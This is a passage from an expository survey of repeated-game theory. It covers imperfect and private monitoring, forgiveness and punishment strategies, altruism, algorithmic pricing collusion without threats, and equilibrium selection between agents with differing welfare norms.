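Signals can be especially weak in a large group, where one person's action barely changes what everyone sees. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers signals that satisfy differential privacy, a standard from computer science which requires that no one person's data noticeably change a published result. When signals meet this standard, players must stay close to a stage-game equilibrium in every round. More generally, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and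 Wolitzky, 2023) shows that the strength of a player's incentives has an upper limit, which depends on the players' patience, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary on the equilibrium path.

### When nobody can tell who shirked

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a game in which players fall short of efficiency however patient they are. Two partners secretly choose how much effort to put into a project. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gets 1 from a success and loses q times the square of their own effort. The table shows the outcomes for q = 2.8.

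| | Effort by each partner | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-game equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Efficient outcome with equal efforts | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |

In the best equilibrium, both partners choose effort 0.5 until the first failure, then switch to the stage-game equilibrium forever. They work harder than is efficient, but success is certain at this effort, so a failure proves that somebody shirked and the partners never punish by mistake. The threat deters shirking if δ is at least about 0.983.

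If they chose the efficient effort instead, the project would fail 29% of the time with nobody at fault. After each failure, they would have to punish both partners, since they could not tell whether bad luck or a lazy partner had caused it. To keep both at the efficient effort, these punishments would have to lower payoffs so much that each partner would get at most 0.07 on average.

The ceiling of 0.30 holds for every δ below 1, although partners who do not discount can reach efficiency. Radner and colleagues give the proof for strategies without randomising and state that the ceiling also holds when partners randomise. For q between about 2.79 and 3, the partners' combined payoff in any equilibrium is lower than in any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least 0.

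A partner whose effort nobody sees must expect better payoffs after a success than after a failure. The target payoff is an average of the two, so the payoff after a success must be above the target. If this holds for both partners, some feasible outcome must be better for both than the target, so the target cannot be efficient. The difficulty disappears if only one player's effort is hidden, as when an owner hires a manager, because the owner can take less after a success so that the manager gets more. Radner had already shown that patient players can come close to efficiency in such games.

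### Signals that identify the deviator

The partners' trouble comes from having a single signal for both of them. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) shows when patient players can overcome noise. The main condition is that, for any two players, there is some combination of actions from which a deviation by one leads to different probabilities of the public outcomes than any deviation by the other would. Under this and some further conditions, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in an equilibrium when players are patient enough. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one lemma, and an *Erratum* supplies a correct proof.

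An alarm fails this condition if it sounds the same whoever defects. It can pass if it identifies a player, even if it often identifies the wrong one, because the players can then shift payoffs away from the player identified. It must still identify a real defector more often than the other player. If it identified either player with equal probability even after a real defection, one round of repayment would no longer deter defection at δ = 0.9, because a defector would average 1.996 and a cooperator 1.982.

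The theorem covers payoffs arbitrarily close to (2, 2), even though each repayment round lowers the pair's total payoff by 2. Very patient players can approach (2, 2) by keeping a running count of blames. Each new blame cancels an earlier one against the other player, and a player repays only when blamed while already two blames behind. False alarms mostly cancel out, and only one in five leads to a repayment round, so the average payoff rises to about 1.996. Defecting still loses a player more than it gains, because it brings their next repayment closer. Raising the limit above two blames makes repayments rarer but requires more patient players. At δ = 0.9 the method fails, because players barely care about a repayment hundreds of rounds away.

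Cartels can lose profit for a different reason than the two partners do. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) attributes the partners' loss to the game having too few outcomes, because many combinations of effort give the same chance of success. The cartel models allow only equilibria that treat all firms alike, so a deviation by one firm affects the price as the same deviation by another would. If firms may treat each other unequally, the loss vanishes as they become very patient.

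### Waiting for stronger evidence

Players can also avoid false punishments by collecting evidence over many rounds, as sports authorities do when they compare an athlete's blood values over time. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have agreed to choose actions at random with certain probabilities but see only the actions chosen. The players keep testing whether each other's choices fit the agreement. Once the evidence against someone is strong enough, the players switch to a stage-game equilibrium forever.

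The first of their two tests keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, even in an endless game. With a 5% limit, a target payoff of 2 and a punishment payoff of 0, players would average at least 1.9. Small deviations may escape detection but gain little. Larger ones go unpunished until the evidence builds up, so players must be more patient. With the running example's payoffs, a 5% limit and an average detection time of 20 rounds, their theorem requires δ to be at least about 0.95, compared with 1/3 when players see everything.

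This test guards only against players who deviate in the same way throughout, and the resulting equilibrium may not be subgame-perfect. The second test judges each block of rounds separately. It guards against deviations that change over time, and the threat is credible after all but improbable histories. But it does not limit the chance of a false punishment over the whole game, so players have to choose which guarantee matters more.

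### Private signals and forgiveness

Punishment is harder to coordinate when players see different signals. Firms that all see the same low price can start a price war together, but if only one player sees a bad signal, the other does not know that a punishment is due and may mistake it for a new offence.

Tit-for-tat does badly under these conditions. Suppose each player misreads the other's last action in 2% of rounds. The first misreading starts the cycle of alternating defections described earlier, and later ones can lead to mutual defection or restore cooperation. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff is 1.74. However rare the errors are, the four possible outcomes occur equally often in the long run, so the average payoff per round falls towards 1.

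*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a more forgiving version found by Ely and Välimäki. After a bad signal, a cooperating player starts defecting only with some probability. After a good signal, a defecting player goes back to cooperating with some probability. In the running example, with 2% errors and δ = 0.9, both probabilities are about 6%, so a cooperating player overlooks about 94% of bad signals. The average payoff is 1.98.

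The probabilities make the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whichever mode the first player is in, so neither player needs to guess what the other has seen. Game theorists call this a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response whatever the other's private history.

Indifference is also a weakness, because players who drift away from the plan have no incentive to return to it. Heller (2017) shows in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how possible opponents behave can upset them.

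Some versions of the folk theorem do not rely on belief-free play. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves one for private signals that are almost public. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves one for nearly all two-player games in which each player's signal can take enough different values, even if the players cannot talk. Iwasaki and colleagues object that the strategies behind such general results are extremely complicated and require almost unlimited patience from the players.

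Some researchers look for simpler strategies for rivals who meet in several markets at once. In one such strategy, a player divides the markets into two groups and always cooperates in the first. If every signal from the first group is bad, the player becomes much more likely to start defecting in the second. A single bad signal among many good ones has little effect. With enough markets, this strategy gives a higher payoff per market than playing Ely and Välimäki's strategy in each market separately.

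Forgiveness works when signals are private because the punisher can decide alone to overlook a bad one. In the example with 2% errors, though, a player who overlooks more than about 94% of bad signals gives the other a reason to defect. The repayment strategy relies instead on contrition, the blamed player's willingness to accept punishment. This limits the damage from a false alarm that both players see, or from a player who defects by accident and knows it. It doesn't help when one player privately misreads the other's cooperation, because the other doesn't know there is anything to repay.

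## Whether seeking efficiency requires willingness to punish

Even the most forgiving strategies in noisy games keep some threat in reserve, which suggests that an agent that wants efficient play must be willing to punish. That conclusion follows from four premises:

- The partner responds to incentives, choosing whatever gives it the highest average payoff in view of how the agent will react.
- No efficient outcome is an equilibrium of the stage game.
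- Nobody else enforces the efficient outcome.
- The agent wants at least its own minmax payoff.

On the Pareto frontier of the running example, the agent gets 0 or more only if the partner cooperates in at least a third of the rounds. By the incentive condition, the partner will cooperate that often only if defecting would lower its continuation payoff. If nobody else would lower that payoff, the agent must do so through its own later play, though the threat may be only to end a favour. However, each of these premises can fail.

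### An agent that always cooperates

An agent that always cooperates with a selfish partner gets -1, and the partner gets 3. This outcome is efficient, so an agent that cares only about efficiency has no need to punish anyone.

Suppose the agent also wants its minmax payoff of 0. If it cooperates with a fixed probability p in every round, whatever happened before, and the partner still defects every time, the average payoffs are (-p, 3p), which are efficient only if p is 1 and give the agent 0 only if p is 0. To get both, the agent has to make its play depend on what the partner did.

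Asking for less does not remove the need for a threat. The worst point on the frontier that such an agent could accept is (0, 8/3), where both cooperate in a third of the rounds and the partner exploits the agent in the rest. The partner still gains 1 by defecting in a cooperative round. It has slightly more to lose than under full cooperation, so the threat of endless defection deters it if δ is at least 3/11, compared with 1/3 under full cooperation.

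An agent that wants the largest total payoff, regardless of who gets it, would also like to stop the partner from defecting, since the payoffs (-1, 3) add up to half the total from mutual cooperation.

### Partners who ignore threats and partners who imagine them

Some partners would cooperate without being threatened. Others ignore threats, like Kang's learning agents, which look only one action ahead. The agent can refuse to be exploited by a partner that ignores threats, but its willingness to punish will not make that partner cooperate.

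Partners who respond to threats act on what they expect the agent to do, which may differ from what it would do. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a 10,000-round game with a known end, a 1% suspicion that the other player is committed to grim trigger sustains cooperation in nearly every round. An agent that would never punish can benefit from that suspicion as long as nobody tests it.

A partner can expose the bluff by defecting once, and noise can also expose it. In the earlier example, with false alarms in 2% of rounds and δ = 0.9, the players must respond to about 57% of alarms with a round of mutual defection. A bluffing agent would miss its first punishment after about 90 rounds on average, and the partner could then defect safely.

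### Altruism

In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. An agent that weights the other player's payoff at least 1/3 as much as its own therefore does best to cooperate in every round. If both players weight payoffs this way, mutual cooperation is a stage-game equilibrium and neither needs a threat.

If only the agent is altruistic, the stage-game equilibrium is for the agent to cooperate and the selfish partner to defect. Friedman's punishment is to return to that equilibrium, which would reward a defector with 3 per round instead of 2.

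The altruist can still have a credible threat, but the ordinary repayment strategy is not one. Suppose the altruist puts a weight of 1/2 on its partner's payoff. It then values mutual cooperation at 3 per round, being exploited at 0.5, and a repayment round, in which it defects while the partner cooperates, at 2.5. It would therefore rather forgive than collect the repayment.

It becomes credible if the partner takes forgiveness as a sign that the altruist will never punish, and defects from then on. At δ = 0.9, collecting the repayment is then worth 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.95 to the altruist, while forgiving is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. The altruist punishes because it wants cooperation to resume. For an altruist with weight a, this works if

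δ ≥ (3a - 1) / (2 + 2a)

An agent that cares about the partner as much as about itself (a = 1) must have a δ of at least 1/2. The partner also needs a δ of at least 1/3 to be patient enough to accept the repayment.

In the running example, altruism on both sides makes cooperation easier to sustain. If each player puts a weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff, the critical discount factor for grim trigger falls from 1/3 to 1/7. In other games altruism can do harm. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayals. Their generosity also invites exploitation, and an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage it.

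In the following game, two altruists can end up worse off than two selfish players. Each player chooses how much effort to put into a shared task.

| | Second player: full effort | Second player: some effort | Second player: no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: full effort** | 8, 8 | 4, 10 | -2, 9 |
| **First player: some effort** | 10, 4 | 6, 6 | -1, 7 |
| **First player: no effort** | 9, -2 | 7, -1 | 0, 0 |

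Selfish players make no effort in the only stage-game equilibrium, and the threat of returning to it sustains full effort if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/5, some effort becomes the best choice whatever the other does. Each player then gets 6 in the stage-game equilibrium, so the threat of returning to it is weaker, and full effort requires δ to be at least 1/3. At δ = 1/4, selfish players can get 8 each, while altruists who rely on this threat get 6.

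The altruists could recover full effort by agreeing on a harsher punishment, such as one round of no effort before returning to full effort. But both would dislike that round, and they could easily talk each other out of the punishment.

Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, find a similar effect in a game played once. Group members choose how much effort to contribute to a common project, and can then give up some of their own payoff to harm those who contributed little. How much a member values another's payoff depends on a fixed level of altruism and on reciprocity, which is positive towards high contributors and negative towards low contributors.

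More altruism makes members less willing to punish, so people can contribute less without being punished. Suppose each unit of effort yields 0.3 for every member and reciprocity has a strength of 0.1. With no altruism, members contribute half of the maximum effort, just enough to avoid punishment. If the weight on others' average payoff rises to 0.04, contributions fall to 0.3 of the maximum, which is what selfish people would contribute if nobody punished. The weight must rise to about 0.67 before contributions return to half.

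Hwang and Bowles's model assumes that people punish out of hostility towards free riders. They acknowledge that altruism might increase punishment if people punished to change the target's behaviour, but they consider this empirically implausible. An agent that punishes only to restore efficient play would be punishing to change behaviour, so their result applies less directly to it than to people who punish out of hostility. They also suggest that a group may do better if its altruists and its reciprocators are different people, because altruism then doesn't hold back those who punish.

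### Unconditional cooperators in a population

An agent that never punishes may do well because others around it would punish. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how such agents can become common. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates does exactly as well as everyone else because nobody defects, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance.

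In the running example, a player who always defects gets 3 per round against an unconditional cooperator but averages only 0.3 against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9. In a mix of the two, once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63% of the population, defectors do better than the 2 per round that everyone else gets. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, since defectors could not have entered a population of tit-for-tat players directly.

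No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can resist every sequence of new strategies. At any Nash equilibrium, some harmless new strategy can enter and allow another to spread, even though the second could not have spread alone. In simulations, play moves back and forth between cooperation and defection. The researchers argue that more sophisticated players would not escape these cycles, and that how new strategies arise matters more than sophistication.

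Hwang and Bowles describe a version in which punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Unconditional cooperators then do better than punishers, because they enjoy the same cooperation without that loss. They replace the punishers, and free riders then replace them. In the very long run, a group could raise its level of cooperation by penalizing unconditional cooperators for leaving the punishing to others.

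Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, ask whether a population could avoid retaliation in normal times and still protect itself. In their model, when the number of defectors passes a threshold, some offspring of unconditional cooperators adopt a "rescue" strategy. This may stop the defectors from taking over and allow unconditional cooperation to return. They derive the rate of switching that best protects unconditional cooperators. No individual cooperator has to retaliate, but the population still responds to defection, as the incentive condition requires.

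### Fines, mediators and readable programs

An agent that can sign an enforceable contract may not have to punish anyone itself. In the running example, a court that fines every defection by slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the best choice in any single round, however impatient the players are. A subsidy for cooperating has the same effect. Hwang and Bowles note that if everyone knows who contributed, a suitable subsidy would make punishment among members redundant. An effective subsidy has to be paid every round, whereas the players never pay an effective fine.

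Under the contract, the court punishes the partner, so the agent doesn't have to. But if the court acts only when somebody complains, the agent must still be willing to complain. If the agent is an altruist who would rather let the partner off, the contract does not deter the partner.

A mediator can do the same job without collecting money. Suppose each player may let a mediator choose its move. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both, and each gets 2. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player, and the other gets at most 0. Both players are therefore willing to use the mediator even if they meet only once.

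Computer programs that can read each other's code can enforce cooperation without an outsider. Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Anyone who submits something else faces defection and gets at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round. The threat is written into the program, so a player cannot back out of it later. However, two programs with slightly different code would defect against each other even if both players intended the same strategy.

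With a mediator or program of this kind, a player never has to carry out a punishment reluctantly, because the player decides only once, before anyone has defected. An agent that objects to punishing in principle would also have to object to this decision.

### Punishment by the community

If players change partners after every round, the victim of a defection cannot retaliate against the defector, but later partners can. In the 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison studied punishment by contagion, in which players who meet a defection start defecting against their own later partners. Cooperation eventually breaks down everywhere, which hurts the defector and everyone else. An agent that takes part in such an arrangement must be willing to defect against people who have done nothing wrong.

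Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that contagious strategies fail if even a small fraction of the population is committed to some fixed behaviour. For example, one person who always defects would set off the contagion even if nobody else cheated. Heller and Mohlin look for arrangements that still work when such people are present, in a large population where each player sees a few of a new partner's past actions.

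If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, everyone defects in the only equilibrium that passes the paper's tests. Cooperation can last if the gain is larger against a defector. Players then cooperate with a partner whose sampled record shows no defections, sometimes defect if it shows one, and always defect if it shows two or more.

The running example falls exactly between the two cases, because defecting always gains 1. The players can cooperate with slightly more information. It is enough for them to learn whether each sampled encounter ended in mutual cooperation, even if they don't learn who defected when it did not. Cooperation is then possible if the gain from defecting is less than half of the loss it causes a cooperating partner. The running example meets this condition, since the gain is 1 and the loss is 3.

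In these arrangements, the agent punishes on behalf of strangers and relies on strangers to do the same for it. Punishing requires little sacrifice, since defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round. In the community that Ali and colleagues describe, the punisher even gains by accepting a favour.

### Leaving the partner

An agent could also respond to a defection by walking away. If the defector has nobody else to play with, this leaves it with a payoff of 0, which is as severe as grim trigger. If it can easily find new partners who don't know its past, losing one partner hurts it only if each new partnership begins with hazing, as in the model of Berker and Conitzer.

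In this setting, no punishment is more effective than leaving. Berker and Conitzer point out that if a player tried to impose something worse, the target would leave anyway. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) contrasts this with the folk theorem, where the threat of punishment alone is enough because nobody can leave.

An agent that prefers leaving to retaliating therefore still has to withhold cooperation from new partners at first, even though they have done nothing wrong. If everyone skipped this hazing out of kindness, a defector in the running example could take 3 from one new partner after another.

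Fleischmann and colleagues allow the two partners to play different roles, which can raise payoffs. In one of their games, two partners who always cooperate get 8 each, but they average 8.5 if they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. One partner can also lose more from hazing than the other. In another game, mutual cooperation gives each partner 99 and a lone defector gets 100. The hazing that sacrifices the least payoff is a single round that gives one partner 5 and the other 50, so one of them loses almost twice as much as the other before cooperation starts.

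### High prices between algorithms that make no threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) presents an apparent counterexample to the claim that players need threats. Two competing sellers use pricing algorithms that contain no threats, and both earn far more than they would under normal competition. Economists had generally attributed high prices between competitors to threats or to a seller's failure to maximise its own profit.

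In each round of the model, the sellers, who have no costs, choose prices on a grid between 0 and 1. The buyer pays the lower price, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so in a stage-game equilibrium both prices are within two grid steps of 0, whereas a monopolist would charge 1.

One seller, called the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Its average profit per round is at least what the best single price would have earned against the other seller's actual prices, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over time. Many standard learning methods have this property. The other seller, called the optimizer, draws its price from the same lottery in every round, whatever has happened before.

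If the optimizer draws its price from a fixed lottery, the learner soon finds the most profitable price and charges it in nearly every round. Suppose the lottery gives every price equal probability and the grid is very fine. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 - p and earns p(1 - p) per round on average. The best price is therefore 1/2, which earns the learner 1/4. The optimizer makes the sale whenever its price is below 1/2, which earns it 1/8 on average. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price.

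Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay high whatever strategy the optimizer uses, not only this lottery, if it earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The learner also gets a share. If the optimizer earns c per round on average, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could therefore have earned c²/8 or more by always charging c/2, and the no-regret property ensures that it earns about that much. These guaranteed amounts are small. For random pricing, the proof guarantees the optimizer only about 1% of the monopoly revenue, compared with 1/8 in the example.

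The optimizer earns the most from a lottery that makes the learner indifferent among all prices from about 0.37 to just below 1. A tiny adjustment then makes the learner choose the highest of them. The learner sells only when the optimizer draws a price of about 1, which happens 37% of the time. In the other rounds, the optimizer sells at a lower price. Each earns about 1/e, or 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found these values numerically for grids of up to 200 prices but did not prove them in general.

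They also show that neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm, provided the learner's algorithm meets the stricter standard of no swap regret. Such an algorithm would not have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. The optimizer then cannot do better than a well-chosen fixed lottery, and the learner is already doing about as well as possible against a fixed lottery. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

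The optimizer does give up an immediate profit in this equilibrium. Since the learner charges almost 1, the optimizer could undercut it slightly in every round and earn almost 1 instead of 0.37. This would not last, because the learner would find that high prices no longer sell and lower its price. The optimizer's restraint therefore depends on how the learner would respond, as the incentive condition requires. In that sense, the learner holds a threat, although nobody wrote it into the algorithm and the learner carries it out just by looking for the most profitable price.

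This would not help an agent in the running example. Defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting against every fixed lottery. In the pricing game, the learner's most profitable price rises when the optimizer charges more, which lets the optimizer influence the learner without reacting to it. Even there, the sellers do not reach the efficient outcome, since together they earn only 74% of what a monopolist would.

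Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disputes the word "collusion" because it requires both parties to be complicit, and the learner does only what any sensible pricing algorithm would do against a stable market. He argues that only the optimizer behaves non-competitively. In his view, the sellers regulators need to restrain are those that optimize over the whole repeated game, whether by threats or by fixed lotteries. He adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from one that sets its prices naively.

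Whether prices stay high depends on both sellers' algorithms. If both use algorithms without swap regret, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two sellers using mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret method that rarely chooses a price if another has done clearly better on average so far.

Other researchers have found more ways for firms to reach high prices without threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms using Q-learning, a method by which an algorithm learns the value of each action by trial and error, can sustain high prices with strategies that contain no punishment. Tests that look for punishment can miss these strategies. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers repeatedly estimate demand with a faulty model and then charge the price that looks best. Although they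 experiment independently, their prices become correlated, which pushes prices up.

These findings show limits to what a ban on threats could achieve. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to the agent's own learning rule, with a guarantee that collusion sustained by threats cannot be a stable outcome of learning. Because the penalty targets retaliation, it would not obviously prevent high prices that arise without retaliation.

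### Withholding cooperation, paying a cost and minmaxing

An agent can be willing to stop cooperating without being willing to hold a partner to the minmax payoff or accept a loss to hurt the partner. Seeking efficiency usually requires only the willingness to stop cooperating.

Friedman's punishment is enough if both players are patient and the agent wants efficient payoffs that give each of them more than some stage-game equilibrium does. The agent only has to stop cooperating and play its part in that equilibrium. If the other player does the same, no other action would give the agent more in the current round. In the running example, the agent can instead use the repayment strategy, which also preserves future cooperation.

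The agent must be willing to accept a loss to punish if the partner would be content without cooperation. An altruist with a selfish partner is in this position because the partner likes the stage-game equilibrium best. Colin is too in Aumann's example, because he can punish Rowena's greedy division only by giving up his own share. But the greedy division is already efficient, since every alternative gives Rowena less. Colin needs the threat of punishment to get a larger share, not to reach an efficient outcome.

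In the Cournot duopoly from the section on renegotiation, two firms that split the monopoly profit equally get half of it each, compared with 4/9 each in the stage-game equilibrium. The threat of returning to that equilibrium deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Less patient firms need a harsher threat, such as flooding the market.

A firm also needs a harsher threat than a return to ordinary competition if it demands more than 5/9 of the monopoly profit. Its rival would then get less than 4/9, and would earn more under competition. However patient the rival is, it will accept these terms only if refusing them leads to something worse than competition.

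## Choosing among many efficient equilibria

An agent willing to punish its partner still has to decide which behaviour to punish, because the same threat can enforce an equal arrangement or an unequal one.

### The range of efficient payoffs

Suppose player 1 defects alone in a share s of the rounds and both players cooperate in the rest. The average payoffs are (2 + s, 2 - 3s). Raising s moves the payoffs along the Pareto frontier, so the outcome is efficient for every s. Player 2 gets more than the minmax payoff of 0 as long as s is below 2/3. At s = 2/3, the payoffs are (8/3, 0). Swapping the roles gives the other half of the frontier. If both players are patient enough, each can therefore get anything from just above 0 to just below 8/3 in an efficient equilibrium.

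If a public lottery makes player 1 defect with probability s in each round, the threat of permanent defection deters player 2 from defecting when δ is at least 1/(3 - 3s).

| Share of rounds in which player 1 defects alone | Player 1 | Player 2 | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 2.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

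Inefficient equilibria fill the area below the frontier. Both players would prefer some efficient equilibrium to any given inefficient one, but they may disagree about which efficient equilibrium to move to. Requiring equilibria to be renegotiation-proof does not settle this, because in this game even the strong version of that requirement rules out no point on the frontier.

### When each agent enforces its own equilibrium

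Suppose two agents with δ = 0.9 have different plans. Agent 1 expects both to cooperate in odd rounds and expects to defect alone in even rounds. Agent 2 expects the same, but with itself as the lone defector. If both agents followed either plan and backed it with grim trigger, they would be in an efficient equilibrium that gives the favoured agent 2.47 and the other 0.58.

Both cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, so each sees the other break the agreement. Both then defect forever, for an average payoff of 0.2 each. Milder punishment does not help. If both use one round of repayment instead of grim trigger, each waits for the other to cooperate, takes the other's defection as a refusal, and restarts the repayment.

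Either agent would do better by giving in, which would get it 0.58 instead of 0.2, but each would rather the other gave in. If both gave in and neither objected to the other's unexpected generosity, they would cooperate in every round and get 2 each, and then either could gain by insisting on its own plan. Choosing a plan is therefore also a game, with the same conflict as the original one and a worse outcome if both hold firm.

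*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) proves that two agents with different welfare functions can each follow a strategy in a repeated game that is optimal under their own function and still hold each other to the minmax payoff or less. A welfare function ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. The proof assumes that the optimal plans involve no randomising and that each player prefers its own plan to the minmax payoff.

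### Agents trained under different norms

Stastny and colleagues also tested the problem in experiments with four games. They trained pairs of agents together, then matched agents from separate training runs, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiating system.

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents have one obvious way to cooperate.
- The Coin Game puts a similar dilemma on a grid, where each player can pick up its own coins or take the other's.
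- In a repeated game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.
- In a bargaining version of the Coin Game, the players can pick up some coins only together, and this benefits one of them more. A more equal arrangement lets the other player take a coin alone from time to time.

In one training method, LOLA, each agent considers how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat for complex games, trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy for use against defectors.

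In the first two games, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a score of 1 means the best possible result under one of the welfare functions, and 0 means that cooperation failed. The tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised total payoff and 0.95 when both also disliked inequality. When one agent maximised the total and the other disliked inequality, they scored 0.12, but with the roles reversed they scored 0.92. A likely reason is that the two welfare functions clash only if the agent that dislikes inequality gains by taking extra coins. The other agent then treats taking them as defection and punishes it.

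Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. If such an agent finds that its partner is following a different function in the set, it picks a function again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. The pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was given the set.

The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following whichever norm its stubborn partner insists on, and this is hard to avoid. If each agent insists on the equilibrium it prefers, neither can get more than it would by accepting the other's, because no agent can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner must be using a strategy that some partner could exploit.

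These experiments leave out some practical difficulties. The agents needed to know each other's rewards, and the researchers chose the set of welfare functions in advance.

### Symmetry

In the running example, fairness seems to be enough to choose an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, the best payoff for the worse-off player, and the largest product of the two payoffs, the criterion in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Stastny and colleagues note that in a symmetric game, where swapping the players changes nothing, every impartial welfare function recommends the same equal treatment if the players can use a shared lottery.

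Symmetry alone does not guarantee efficiency, since mutual defection is also symmetric. It also requires the players to compare their payoffs on a common scale. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 4 changes nobody's incentives, so the same strategies are equilibria, but the three criteria now disagree.

| Criterion | Player 1 | Player 2, on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 10.67 |
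| Largest product | 2 | 8 |
| Best for the worse-off player | 2.46 | 2.46 |

The first row is a limit that equilibria can approach but not reach. The product criterion still selects mutual cooperation because rescaling one player's payoffs does not change which outcome has the largest product. The other two criteria favour opposite players, so two agents that sincerely want an efficient and fair outcome could demand very different things.

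### Reputations for stubbornness

Another approach derives the division from how the players bargain. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) lets players offer each other enforceable contracts for the rest of the game while they continue to play it. Each player has a small chance of being a "behavioural type", who follows a fixed rule. One such type demands a certain payoff, accepts nothing less, and takes the same action until the other player gives in. An ordinary player can imitate a behavioural type, so each waits for the other to concede.

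Suppose in the running example player 1 demands 2 and player 2 demands 2.5, which leaves 0.5 for player 1. Both defect while they wait. Player 2 loses 2 per round by waiting, for a possible gain of only 0.5, so player 2 will wait only if player 1 seems likely to give in soon. Player 1 loses 0.5 per round for a possible gain of 1.5, so player 1 will wait even if player 2 is much less likely to give in.

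In equilibrium, an imitator in player 1's position must concede at a rate that makes waiting just worthwhile for player 2. This rate is 12 times player 2's, so as time passes without a concession, player 2 becomes convinced that player 1 is truly stubborn much faster than the reverse. To balance this, player 2 must often concede at the start. If each believes there is a 1% chance that the other's demand is genuine, player 2 concedes immediately about 98.5% of the time, so player 1, who made the more modest demand, usually wins.

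In general, the outcome approaches what Nash called bargaining with threats as behavioural types become rarer. Each player chooses an action to take if talks fail, and the players then agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the resulting payoffs. In the running example, both threaten to defect, and the result is (2, 2). In other games, a player who can hurt the other without losing much gets more.

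Abreu and Pearce need both contracts and behavioural types for this prediction. With contracts alone, a folk theorem still holds on the efficient frontier. Without contracts, small doubts about the other player's type usually do not help select an equilibrium, because once both players show that they are ordinary, they are back in the original game with all its equilibria. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) reaches the same division by a different argument, but again for games with contracts.

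The 2007 result also depends on behavioural types announcing themselves truthfully at the start. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, drops this assumption and finds that almost any efficient payoffs above the minmax are possible again. Some types may be "soft": they look stubborn but tend to give in later. A player who faces an apparently stubborn opponent may keep waiting in the hope that the opponent is soft, which reduces the gain from imitating a stubborn type. In Wolitzky's example, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. If soft types are nine times as common as truly stubborn ones, a player can get anything from just above 0.1 to just below 1.9.

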